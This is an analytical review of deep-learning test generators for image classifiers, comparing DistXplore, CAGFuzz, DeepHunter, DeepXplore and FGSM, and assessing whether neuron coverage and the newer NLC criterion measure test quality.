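DistXplore optimises a whole test suite. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DistXplore*, wanted failures that are hard to detect, and reasoned that a set of altered 4s would be harder to detect if the network's scores for it looked like its scores for real 9s. They measure the gap with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples:

$$MMD(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)$$

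Here $X$ holds the network's raw class scores for $m$ altered images, $Y$ holds its scores for $n$ training images of the target class, and $k$ measures similarity. If the average similarity is 0.9 within $X$, 0.8 within $Y$ and 0.2 between them, the MMD is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.3. If the average similarity between $X$ and $Y$ rises to 0.85, the MMD falls to zero.

DistXplore starts with 100 seeds from one class and makes 100 altered versions of the whole set. A genetic algorithm then keeps the best version, exchanges images between the others and mutates some of them with transformations like DeepHunter's. This process runs for up to 30 rounds for each pair of source and target classes. DistXplore needs the raw class scores and some training images, but no gradients or hidden activations. The seed's label is the oracle.

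Wang, Xie and colleagues compared DistXplore with 14 other methods, including PGD, DeepHunter and RobOT, and report more than twice as many errors on average. The tools did not have equal running times. On LeNet-5 with MNIST, the results were:

| Tool | Errors | Time | Seeds with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 9,602 | 159 s | 89% |
| DeepHunter, boundary coverage | 6,446 | 759 s | 95% |
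| DeepHunter, k-multisection coverage | 3,414 | 1,260 s | 61% |

DistXplore found the most errors in the least time, but DeepHunter with boundary coverage succeeded on more seeds. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that DistXplore succeeded on fewer because it brings the whole suite closer to another class and doesn't require every image in it to fail.

The detection results are more relevant to DistXplore's purpose. A detector called Attack as Defense caught 68% of DistXplore's errors on LeNet-5, about 80% of DeepHunter's and all of PGD's. An error count does not measure this difference, which matters to a developer who already uses a detector.

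### The tools side by side

In the table, "activations" means the outputs of hidden neurons.

| Tool | Year | What changes | What is optimised | Oracle | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2014 | Pixels, in one step of ε | Loss | Seed's label | Weights |
| DeepXplore | 2017 | Pixels, under constraints such as lighting | Disagreement and a new neuron's output | Disagreement between networks | Weights of all networks |
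| DeepHunter | 2018 | Whole image, by chains of transformations | A chosen coverage criterion | Seed's label | Activations |
| DLFuzz | 2018 | Pixels | Rival classes' scores and chosen neurons' outputs | Same network's prediction for the seed | Weights |
| DeepTest | 2018 | Road images, by transformations | Neuron coverage | Limited change in steering angle | Activations |
| TensorFuzz | 2018 | Input, by random mutation | Distance from stored activations | Any property the tester specifies | Activations |
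| AdvGAN | 2018 | Pixels, by a trained generator | Misclassification and realism | Seed's label | Weights during training only |
| DeepFault | 2019 | Pixels | Suspicious neurons' outputs | Seed's label | Weights |
| ADAPT | 2020 | Pixels | Outputs of neurons chosen by a learned strategy | Seed's label | Weights |
| SINVAD | 2020 | Latent code of an autoencoder | Change in the classifier's output | Seed's label or disagreement | Outputs |
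| DeepSensor | 2022 | Pixels | Number of influential neurons activated | Seed's label | Activations, with the ability to switch neurons off |
| DistXplore | 2023 | A suite of images, by transformations | Similarity to another class's scores | Seed's label | Raw class scores and training images |
| Mimicry | 2025 | Latent code of StyleGAN | Closeness to the boundary between classes | Class the generator was told to draw | Class scores |
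| First-flip search | 2026 | Truncation of a StyleGAN code | First value of ψ that changes the prediction | Class the generator was told to draw | Class scores |

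## The CAGFuzz comparison of all three baselines

*CAGFuzz*, a November 2019 paper by Pengcheng Zhang, Qiyin Dai and Patrizio Pelliccione, uses FGSM, DeepXplore and DeepHunter as baselines. The researchers took 2,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, altered them with each tool, and counted how many of the altered images a network misclassified. Their own tool, CAGFuzz, found the most errors on every dataset. DeepXplore found the fewest, with error rates below 2%, although its developers, Pei and colleagues, had reported success on most of their seeds two years earlier.

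### From car to truck and back

CAGFuzz makes its images with CycleGAN, a generative model that learns to translate between two collections of pictures, such as photographs and paintings. The developers divide each dataset into two halves, X and Y. Their sample pictures show pairs such as cars and trucks, dogs and cats, and horses and deer. One generator, $P$, learns to turn images from X into images that look like Y, and a second, $Q$, learns the reverse. As in AdvGAN, each generator trains against a discriminator. For $P$ and its discriminator $D_Y$, the training objective is

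$$\min_P \max_{D_Y} \; E_y[\log D_Y(y)] + E_x[\log(1 - D_Y(P(x)))]$$

where $D_Y$ outputs its estimate of the probability that an image is real. If it gives a real truck 0.9 and a translated car 0.2, the objective is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If $P$ improves until its translated car scores 0.5, the objective falls to about −0.80. The discriminator tries to push the value back up.

This objective alone would allow $P$ to turn every car into the same truck. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle consistency loss, which measures how far an image is from its original after a round trip:

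$$L_{cycle} = E_x\big[\lVert Q(P(x)) - x \rVert_1\big] + E_y\big[\lVert P(Q(y)) - y \rVert_1\big]$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute pixel differences. If three pixels start at 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 and come back as 0.52, 0.19 and 0.90, the loss for that image is 0.03.

CAGFuzz uses the round-trip image $Q(P(x))$ as its test input. For example, $P$ turns a car into something like a truck, and $Q$ turns the result back into a car. Any remaining differences from the original image are the change under test.

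The generators do not use the network under test. The developers consider this an advantage because the same images can test any network, whereas FGSM tailors its images to one. Zhang later worked with Ji, Huang and others on *TAEFuzz*, a tool with the same aim. It uses adversarial examples that transfer between networks.

However, nothing in CycleGAN's training pushes the images towards errors. The cycle loss pulls them back towards the seed, so the test images differ from the seed only in what the training failed to remove. A better-trained CycleGAN would probably find fewer errors. The developers acknowledge that they can't control the changes, and they don't report how long they trained the generators.

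### The similarity filter and coverage feedback

To limit the change, CAGFuzz passes the seed and each new image through VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, and takes a list of 4,096 outputs from near its end. It compares the two lists with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

For lists of only two values, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (0, 5) have a similarity of 20/25 = 0.8.

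*CAGFuzz* gives two versions of the filter. In the overview, the tool keeps images whose similarity to the seed is above 0.9. In the algorithm, it keeps the five most similar images, whatever their scores. If ten images all score 0.8, the first version keeps none and the second keeps five.

CAGFuzz also relies on the filter to justify its oracle. The developers argue that an image with similar deep features must still have the seed's label, so any other prediction is an error. This is reasonable for photographs, because VGG-19 learned to recognise objects in them. For handwritten digits, it would help to know whether a 4 and a 9 reliably score below 0.9, but the developers don't test this. On ImageNet, VGG-19 is also one of the networks under test, so the filter may discard some images that would have changed its prediction. This would put CAGFuzz at a disadvantage.

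Images that pass the filter go to the network under test. If a new image activates more neurons than the image it came from, CAGFuzz adds it to the pool for further changes. In the paper's example, a seed activates 32 of 100 neurons and the new image activates 35, which counts as new coverage. But earlier images may have already activated all 35 of those neurons, in which case the coverage of the whole test set stays the same. CAGFuzz would also reject an image that activates only 30 neurons, even if no earlier image had activated any of them.

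CAGFuzz then picks the next image with a rule that strongly favours recent additions:

$$h(b_i, t) = \frac{e^{t_i - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which image $b_i$ entered the pool. If three images entered at times 1, 2 and 3, their chances of being picked are about 9%, 24% and 67%. In the DeepHunter experiments on LeNet-4, rules that favour recent images found a third as many errors as a uniform random choice, so favouring them may not have helped CAGFuzz.

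### The protocol

The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. The developers trained three networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and downloaded three trained networks for ImageNet.
2. They measured each network's neuron coverage on its training data and called this the original coverage.
3. They measured coverage again on the images that each tool generated.
4. For the error count, they drew 2,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset.
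5. They altered these images with all four tools, which gave 2,000 generated images per tool and dataset.
6. They counted every generated image that the network misclassified, using the seed's label as the oracle.

They ran the public code for FGSM and DeepXplore. For DeepHunter they wrote their own substitute, because they found no open-source version.

### Coverage results

The table gives neuron coverage in percent. The accuracy column shows how the networks performed before the tests. The ImageNet accuracies must be top-5 figures, since VGG-19's top-1 accuracy is only about 71%.

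| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Original | FGSM | DeepHunter | DeepXplore | CAGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 98.25 | 38.46 | 38.46 | 53.84 | 57.69 | 46.15 |
| MNIST | LeNet-4 | 98.75 | 72.41 | 72.41 | 80.17 | 81.89 | 79.31 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.63 | 86.44 | 86.44 | 88.98 | 87.28 | 93.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 86.84 | 50.99 | 47.30 | 59.71 | 55.39 | 62.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 77.26 | 55.33 | 55.47 | 57.34 | 56.02 | 58.51 |
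| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 82.86 | 75.04 | 75.33 | 78.62 | 75.37 | 75.74 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 92.6 | 13.33 | 13.91 | 14.07 | 13.68 | 14.54 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 92.7 | 13.98 | 14.74 | 15.24 | 14.01 | 16.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 96.43 | 76.88 | 77.28 | 76.44 | 77.96 | 78.26 |

CAGFuzz has the highest coverage on six of the nine networks, DeepXplore on two and DeepHunter on one. The developers conclude that CAGFuzz works especially well on deep networks and credit its similarity filter. But on the three ImageNet networks, CAGFuzz leads the next-best tool by only 0.47, 1.12 and 0.30 percentage points, and the developers didn't run it without the filter.

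Averaged over the nine networks, CAGFuzz and the DeepHunter substitute tie at 58.27% coverage, 4.62 points above the original coverage. DeepXplore raises coverage by 4.05 points on average, and FGSM lowers it by 0.17.

The tools' generated images must have replaced the training images used for the "original" column rather than been added to them. Adding images can never lower neuron coverage, yet coverage on the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 fell from 50.99% to 47.30% under FGSM. The paper doesn't give the number of generated images in this experiment, and a tool that supplied more of them would have had an advantage.

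The CAGFuzz paper also gives no value for the activation threshold $t$ in the DeepXplore formula, which it repeats with the misprint. The same threshold presumably applied to all the tools, but a different one could have changed their ranking.

The neuron totals are uncertain too. The LeNet-1 figures correspond to 20, 20, 28, 30 and 24 of its 52 neurons. The LeNet-4 figures correspond to whole numbers of neurons out of 116, but the paper lists 148 neurons for that network. The LeNet-5 figures correspond to whole numbers out of 118 or 236, but the paper lists 268. The coverage code probably skipped some layers.

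### Error results

The tools differ much more clearly in their error counts. The percentages are recomputed from the counts, out of 2,000 images per dataset and 6,000 in total.

| Dataset | FGSM | DeepHunter | DeepXplore | CAGFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 162 (8.1%) | 670 (33.5%) | 34 (1.7%) | 894 (44.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 (3.5%) | 193 (9.7%) | 20 (1.0%) | 284 (14.2%) |
| ImageNet | 278 (13.9%) | 456 (22.8%) | 18 (0.9%) | 720 (36.0%) |
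| Total | 509 (8.5%) | 1,319 (22.0%) | 72 (1.2%) | 1,898 (31.6%) |

The total of 72 potential errors in the developers' text is therefore DeepXplore's, and the total of 1,898 is CAGFuzz's. CAGFuzz found 44% more errors than the DeepHunter substitute, 3.7 times as many as FGSM and 26 times as many as DeepXplore. In their conclusion, the developers write that CAGFuzz can detect "thousands of erroneous behaviors", which somewhat overstates the 1,898 it found.

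The ranking is the same on all three datasets, and the gaps are too large to result from which 2,000 images the developers drew. The smallest gap between CAGFuzz and DeepHunter, on CIFAR-10, is 4.6 percentage points, with a sampling error of about one point. If the comparison is misleading, the more likely cause is how the developers set up the tools.

Each dataset has three networks but only one error count per tool. The paper doesn't specify whether that count is for one network or the total for all three. If it is the total, there were 6,000 chances to fail per dataset, and every percentage in the table should be a third as large. The ranking would stay the same, but the uncertainty makes the rates hard to compare with those from other studies.

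The baselines also rank differently on coverage and errors. DeepXplore raised average coverage almost as much as CAGFuzz did but found only a small fraction of the errors. FGSM barely changed coverage but found seven times as many errors as DeepXplore.

### FGSM without an ε

The paper prints the FGSM formula but gives no value for ε. The results suggest that it was very small. Ghamizi and colleagues found that FGSM with ε = 8/255 made an ordinary network misclassify about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. In the CAGFuzz comparison, the figure was 3.5%. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues reached an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network at ε = 0.25, compared with 8.1% here. The networks differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. FGSM's coverage on all three LeNets also matches the original coverage to two decimal places, as it might if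 FGSM had hardly changed the images.

A second possible explanation is that the developers generated the FGSM images on one network and tested them on another, which usually makes the attack weaker. In a separate retraining experiment, they generated FGSM images for each network and added coverage feedback to FGSM, but they don't say whether they did either for the error count.

Either explanation would favour CAGFuzz, DeepXplore and DeepHunter over FGSM. A large ε would have favoured FGSM but might have made the images unreadable.

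### DeepXplore without its other networks

The paper doesn't name the networks that DeepXplore compared, the constraint on the images, the step size or the weights λ1 and λ2.

In the original experiment, Pei and colleagues used 2,000 seeds and the same three ImageNet designs, and found nearly one difference per seed. The CAGFuzz experiment found 18 errors, about one hundredth as many.

The count of 2,000 generated images is also puzzling. DeepXplore saves only images that cause a disagreement, so all 2,000 would be errors by its own rule. The developers must therefore have included images from failed searches or applied a different oracle, perhaps checking each image against the seed's label on a single network. With three networks and a random target, roughly a third of the disagreements would still count under that check, which would mean hundreds of ImageNet errors.

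The developers suggest that DeepXplore did badly because it "does not use any constraints" on the images it generates. But it has several, including the lighting constraint, and removing constraints should make errors easier to find because the search can then change the image in more ways. A faulty setup or an early cut-off seems more likely. The 72 errors are therefore weak evidence about DeepXplore, and any problem with its setup makes every other tool in the table look better by comparison.

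### Eight transformations in place of DeepHunter

For the DeepHunter column, CAGFuzz's developers wrote their own implementation of DeepHunter's eight image transformations. They cite the 2018 preprint but mention implementing only the transformations, not the pool of images, the selection rule or the limits on changes. The text introducing the error counts refers to guidance by neuron coverage, so their version may have used some feedback, but the paper doesn't describe it.

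If the developers applied only one transformation to each seed, they left out the part of DeepHunter that builds up changes over many steps. Xie and colleagues found about five times as many errors on LeNet-4 with the full method as with random testing without feedback. Their experiment let one seed produce many errors, so that ratio can't be applied directly to this comparison. Still, the difference is much larger than CAGFuzz's 44% lead over the substitute, so the real DeepHunter might have come first.

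The transformation ranges could have had the opposite effect. The paper doesn't report how far the substitute could rotate, shear or blur an image. Wide ranges would have raised its count, partly with images for which the seed's label was no longer correct.

### Budget, training data and checks

The remaining gaps concern the comparison as a whole:

| Question | What the paper reports | Which tool the gap could favour |
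|---|---|---|
| Did every tool produce the same number of images? | 2,000 per dataset, but the text defines ten versions per seed | CAGFuzz, if it chose 2,000 images from 20,000 |
| Did every tool have the same running time? | No times, for generating images or for training CycleGAN | CAGFuzz, whose setup is the slowest |
| Did any tool use extra training data? | CycleGAN trained on each dataset; the filter uses a network trained on ImageNet | CAGFuzz |
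| Did people check the labels? | No check of the generated images | The tools that changed images most, probably DeepHunter and perhaps CAGFuzz |
| Did the developers repeat the runs? | Only for one retraining experiment, five times | Any tool that had a lucky run |

The ten versions per seed matter because the developers define an error as a misclassification of any of them. Ten versions of 2,000 seeds would make 20,000 images, and the paper doesn't explain how the developers reduced these to 2,000. CAGFuzz gained little if they kept one version per seed by similarity alone, since the most similar version is the least likely to fail, but it may have gained more if they preferred versions that raised coverage. It is also unclear how the versions differ, because a standard CycleGAN always returns the same output for the same image.

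CAGFuzz needs extra training data by design, which may not matter to a tester with a large dataset. However, its developers divide the whole dataset to train the generators and put the same examples into the pool, without separating training images from test images. The generators may therefore have trained on the 2,000 seeds. This could even have hurt CAGFuzz, because a CycleGAN reproduces familiar images more closely, which would probably lower the error count. Either way, we don't know how the tool would perform on new images.

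Three observers took part in the study, but their task was to exchange images at random between X and Y. The CAGFuzz paper doesn't report any check of whether a person would agree with the seed's label for the 1,898 errors. The round trip makes this check especially important, because a cat image translated into a dog-like version and back may keep traces of the dog. On MNIST, CAGFuzz made networks with more than 98% accuracy fail on 44.7% of its images, supposedly through changes too small to see. This may reflect a real weakness in the networks, or visible changes to some of the digits.

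### A common design

CAGFuzz is typical in what it measures. In a July 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues found that studies most often measure a test generator by the number of error-revealing inputs it produces with given testing resources. They list the 2022 journal version of CAGFuzz among the 36 studies that report the number or share of errors. By the survey's lists, 22 of those 36 also report coverage, as CAGFuzz does.

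Studies much less often report the details that would make such counts comparable:

| What the study reports | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Number or share of error-revealing inputs | 36 |
| Coverage reached or gained | 29 |
| Diversity of the errors | 9 |
| Effect of switching or removing coverage guidance | 8 |
| Number of seeds that led to an error | 3 |
| Number of inputs generated within a fixed time | 3 |

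Of the 36 studies that count errors, 20 checked input validity using automatic measures, inspection by people, or both, so a validity check was a realistic expectation for a study of this type. CAGFuzz is one of the other 16, which the survey lists under neither type of check.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the field lacks standard benchmarks and evaluation protocols, and that differences in setup make results hard to compare across studies. They also write that researchers haven't yet established how much coverage guidance contributes to finding errors.

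## Whether higher neuron coverage means better tests

Researchers who report coverage usually assume that tests which activate more neurons are better tests. Comparing different tools can't check this, because the tools differ in much besides coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead varied how strongly a single test generator favoured coverage, and measured the effect on the errors, the images and the predictions.

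### An attack with a coverage term

They began with two existing attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (CW), which searches for a very small change that alters the prediction. Neither attack targets hidden neurons, so they added a term that penalises a layer for concentrating its activity in a few neurons. With this term, the CW search minimises

$$\alpha \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_l div(out_l(x+\delta), U)$$

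Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, and $L$ is a loss that falls as the network $h$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The last term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the outputs of layer $l$ with a uniform distribution $U$, in which every neuron responds equally. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. For a layer with two neurons, it is about 0.37 when they account for 90% and 10% of the activity, and 0.02 when they account for 60% and 40%. The weight λ took seven values between 0 and 100,000.

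The experiments cover eight networks: four for MNIST, a ResNet-56 and a DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10, and two versions of the DAVE-2 driving network. Varying the attack settings, the layers and λ produced 2,095 test suites. Each suite had 100 images, drawn equally from all classes. Keeping the size fixed was important because a larger suite tends to cover more neurons, whatever its quality.

The term usually raised coverage. At a threshold of t = 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of the neurons on average, and the altered images covered 17.2% more in relative terms. On one DAVE-2 network at t = 0.75, however, average coverage fell by 16.2%. These coverage levels aren't comparable with those in most of the tool papers. The study reports 532,490 neurons for ResNet-56, which is possible only if it counts every position of every filter separately.

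### Errors, naturalness and predicted classes

Harel-Canada and colleagues judged each suite in three ways. They measured errors by the attack success rate, the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For the driving networks, they sorted steering angles into 25 intervals and treated each as a class.

Naturalness was measured with two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high when a separate network recognises one clear class in each image and many classes across the suite. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, so a lower value is better. MNIST was left out of this part because both scores were developed on photographs.

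To detect bias in the predictions, they borrowed a measure of evenness from ecology:

$$E = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log |C|}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of predictions that fall in class $k$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes. If a network spreads its predictions evenly over the ten digits, E is 1. If half are 8s and half are 3s, E is 0.30, and if all are 8s, E is 0.

Each measure has 64 correlations with coverage, one for every combination of network, attack, threshold and, for naturalness, score. Harel-Canada and colleagues called a correlation strong if it reached 0.7. In the table, a correlation between higher coverage and higher FID counts as negative.

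| Measure | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The correlations with errors depend heavily on the threshold:

| Network and attack | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over networks, CW | −0.38 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average over networks, PGD | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
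| Ten-layer MNIST network, CW | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-56, CW | −0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-56, PGD | −0.11 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Both strong positive correlations come from the ten-layer MNIST network under CW. For the same suites, the correlation is −0.67 at t = 0, so a researcher could have reported a positive or a negative relationship by choosing the threshold. The ResNet-56 results favor coverage most, with moderate positive correlations at most thresholds under both attacks.

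The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that higher coverage leads to fewer defects being detected. Most of the averages are so close to zero that the data are better evidence of no consistent relationship than of harm from higher coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and don't call neuron coverage useless.

The experiment also makes it hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the method used to raise it. Adding the coverage term lowered the average attack success rate from 65% to 35% at the largest λ. But the term and the attack objective both shape the same small change to the image, and almost any second objective would lower the success rate somewhat. The drop therefore doesn't show that an image which activates more neurons is a worse test.

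The results for naturalness are more consistent. FID rose with coverage in 24 of 32 cases. In one pair of suites, the first had 29% coverage and an FID of 0.10, while the second had 33% coverage, an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images.

The bias has a simple cause. Some digits activate more neurons than others, and in MNIST the 8s ranked near the top at most thresholds, while the 6s ranked last on average. An easy way to raise coverage is therefore to make other digits look more like 8s to the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised their coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of all the images as 8s. (They report an evenness of 0.26 for this suite, which doesn't fit the formula. With 45% of predictions in one class, E can't fall below 0.30.)

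They also ran the public code of DeepXplore and DeepTest on MNIST and driving images. None of the correlations between coverage and the three measures was strong enough to support using coverage as a goal for DeepXplore, and only one was for DeepTest. Both tools turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer.

### How coverage rises without better tests

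Part of the explanation is that Harel-Canada and colleagues followed DeepXplore in rescaling each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer's four neurons output 10, 1, 1 and 0. The rescaled values are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so coverage at t = 0.2 is 25%. If the image changes and the strongest neuron's output drops to 4, the rescaled values become 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and coverage rises to 75% even though no neuron has become more active. The coverage term rewards this kind of levelling, so some of the coverage gains in the experiment may come from strong neurons getting weaker.

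Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which combinations of neurons activate. If one neuron in a driving network responds to vehicles and another to stop signs, a single picture with both covers both neurons. Adding a picture with only a stop sign doesn't increase coverage, although the network might fail on it. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ on-off patterns, but the pattern with every neuron on is enough for full coverage. Real neurons are less specific than those in this example. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite visualisations of a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and it's unclear which of these a tester has covered when the neuron activates.

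Strange inputs can produce unusual neuron outputs without causing errors. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, added CW perturbations to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing any of the network's predictions. These images raised ResNet-50's neuron boundary coverage, which counts outputs outside the range seen in training, by 3.33 percentage points. The full set of 10,000 unaltered test images did not raise it. A tester choosing between the two sets by boundary coverage would pick the 1,000 perturbed images, even though they reveal no new errors.

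Jin and colleagues point out that criteria based on the range of a neuron's outputs during training may miss defects caused by polluted data or incomplete training, because these criteria rely on the model being well trained.

### Tools scored on what they optimise

Comparing testing tools by neuron coverage is circular when only some of them optimise it. DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepHunter and ADAPT all use coverage to guide their search, while FGSM does not. If those four cover more neurons than FGSM, they are working as designed, but we still don't know whether they are better at testing. The choice of coverage criterion also affects comparisons among the four, since each has an advantage on the criterion that guides it. A tool can score high on that criterion without finding many errors, as DeepHunter's own results on LeNet-1 showed.

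The evidence for the DeepGauge criteria has the same problem. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and showed that coverage tended to rise. But adding images can never lower coverage under these criteria, so a rise by itself proves little. The experiment needs a comparison in which an equal number of new ordinary images is added instead.

Finding more errors doesn't by itself show that higher coverage makes better tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper by Li, Ma, Xu and Cao, argues that the errors credited to high coverage more likely come from a search aimed at adversarial examples. DeepXplore fits this explanation, because it found more differences between networks when Pei and colleagues switched off its coverage term. The clearest way to separate the effect of coverage from that of the search is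 to run one tool with and without coverage guidance and keep everything else the same, but few of the studies that Guo and colleagues surveyed did this.

### Coverage and more robust models

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, ran such a comparison on YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people in pictures of crowds. They altered images with either natural changes, such as to brightness and contrast, or an attack that floods the output with false detections. An altered image counted as a bug if the detector's mean average precision (mAP), which penalises missed people and false alarms, fell to 60% or less of its value on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered image also had to reach higher coverage than its original.

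They then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the detector. The table gives the average improvement over the original detector, in percent:

| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage requirement | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean images | 26.29 | 25.93 |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.25 | 63.46 |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.71 | 39.34 |
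| Adversarial | Clean images | 26.35 | 27.16 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial images | 63.50 | 67.19 |
| Adversarial | Corrupted images | 35.93 | 36.38 |

Retraining without the coverage requirement did better in five of the six rows. Each average in the "without" column comes from only two retrained detectors, compared with eight in the other column, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, nothing suggests that the requirement helped. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared each altered image only with its own original, as CAGFuzz does. An image could therefore pass by activating neurons that earlier bugs had already covered, so the experiment doesn't test whether increasing the whole suite's coverage is useful.

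At t = 0.25, the corrupted images covered the fewest neurons in the original detector but lowered its accuracy the most. Coverage was 64.8% on clean images, 69.3% on adversarial images and 63.7% on corrupted images. The detector's mAP was 43.5% on the clean images, 28.7% on the adversarial ones and 25.3% on the corrupted ones.

In an earlier study, from 2019, Dong, Zhang and others examined 100 networks for MNIST and CIFAR to see whether high test coverage indicates that the network itself is robust. According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues' summary, Dong's team attacked the networks with FGSM, CW and JSMA, and computed several coverage criteria. They measured robustness with the global Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and with CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

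They found that networks with high coverage were not necessarily robust, and that robust networks did not necessarily have high coverage. Retrained networks with higher coverage did not necessarily become more robust either. The coverage criteria correlated with one another, but they all derive from the same neuron outputs, so the correlation doesn't validate any of them.

### Neural coverage, a criterion for whole layers

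Some researchers conclude from these results that coverage should not be measured by counting single neurons. Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed neural coverage (NLC), which treats a whole layer as the unit and measures how widely its outputs spread. NLC has no activation threshold or other setting to choose.

NLC starts with the variance of each neuron's output over the test suite. It then adds the covariances, which show whether two neurons rise and fall together. For a network with layers $l$ of $m_l$ neurons each,

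$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

where $\varsigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $\varsigma_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with variance 4, and their covariance is 1. The layer then contributes (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

Yuan and colleagues argue that NLC is strongly correlated with a test suite's diversity and ability to reveal errors. Their main evidence comes from ranking test suites by coverage. For diversity, they made noisy copies of 100 test images to build two suites, one as large as the real test set and one ten times as large. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the real test set first and the smaller set of copies last. The table shows how much coverage each suite added to that of the training data on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10. NLC has no unit, and the other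 values are percentage points.

| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 2.10 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52 | 26.96 | 28.37 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Only NLC gave the expected order. K-multisection coverage scores were three times as high for the noisy copies as for the real images. NLC also gave the expected order for a small text network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its scores were 1,279.8 for the real reviews, 133.0 for the larger set of copies with shuffled words and 11.0 for the smaller one.

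Yuan and colleagues expected adversarial examples, which cause errors, to score higher than ordinary test images. On the same ResNet-50, NLC was 1.0 for the test images, 2.4 for CW examples and 22.9 for PGD examples. Neuron coverage at t = 0.75 was higher for the test images, at 2.15 points, than for the CW examples (0.90) or the PGD examples (1.43).

They also used each criterion to guide a fuzzer that starts from 1,000 seeds. The table gives the errors found and the number of images the fuzzer kept:

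| Guidance | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| None (random mutation) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |

The best evidence for coverage guidance is that NLC found far more errors than random mutation, and its images scored slightly better on both measures of naturalness. Plain neuron coverage found fewer errors than random mutation, although a larger share of the images it kept were errors.

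The size of NLC's lead is less certain. Like MindSpore's fuzzer, this one returns misclassified images to the pool, so errors can multiply, and it checks each new image only against its immediate parent, so changes can build up. NLC rises with even slight shifts in a layer's outputs, so a fuzzer guided by it accepts new images easily and may benefit most from both effects. Random mutation had no validity check.

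### A 2026 critique of NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion. Coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test, but the variance that NLC relies on can. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the suite still contains the first two inputs.

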